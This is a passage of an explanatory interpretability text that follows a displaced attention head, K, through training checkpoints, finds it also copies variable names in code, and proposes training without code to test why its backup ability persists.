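At the step 20,000 checkpoint, J did nothing and removing K raised the loss by 0.030 nats. By step 40,000, J had taken over K's role. K is therefore a displaced head that kept its old ability, which could not be determined from the finished model alone.

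The ability unexpectedly lasted through the next 100,000 steps. At this model's learning rate of 0.0003 and weight decay of 0.1, that much training should have almost erased a circuit that the gradient no longer maintained. K's circuits still have the same structure and nearly the same strength, so something has been maintaining them.

The researchers then test K on many kinds of text and find that it also copies variable names in computer code. Removing K raises the loss on code by 0.005 nats and has no measurable effect elsewhere, so K is functional on code and serves as a backup on ordinary names. Code makes up a fifth of the training text, so the increase on code accounts for the whole average rise of 0.001 nats.

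K's ability to replace J could be a by-product of its work on code, or training could be maintaining it because K supplies names on the rare occasions when J misses them. Both explanations fit all the measurements so far, since the benefit from those rare occasions could be too small to detect. To test them, the researchers could continue training the model on text without code. The ability should fade over the next 100,000 steps if it is a by-product, but if it persists, something in the remaining text must be maintaining it.
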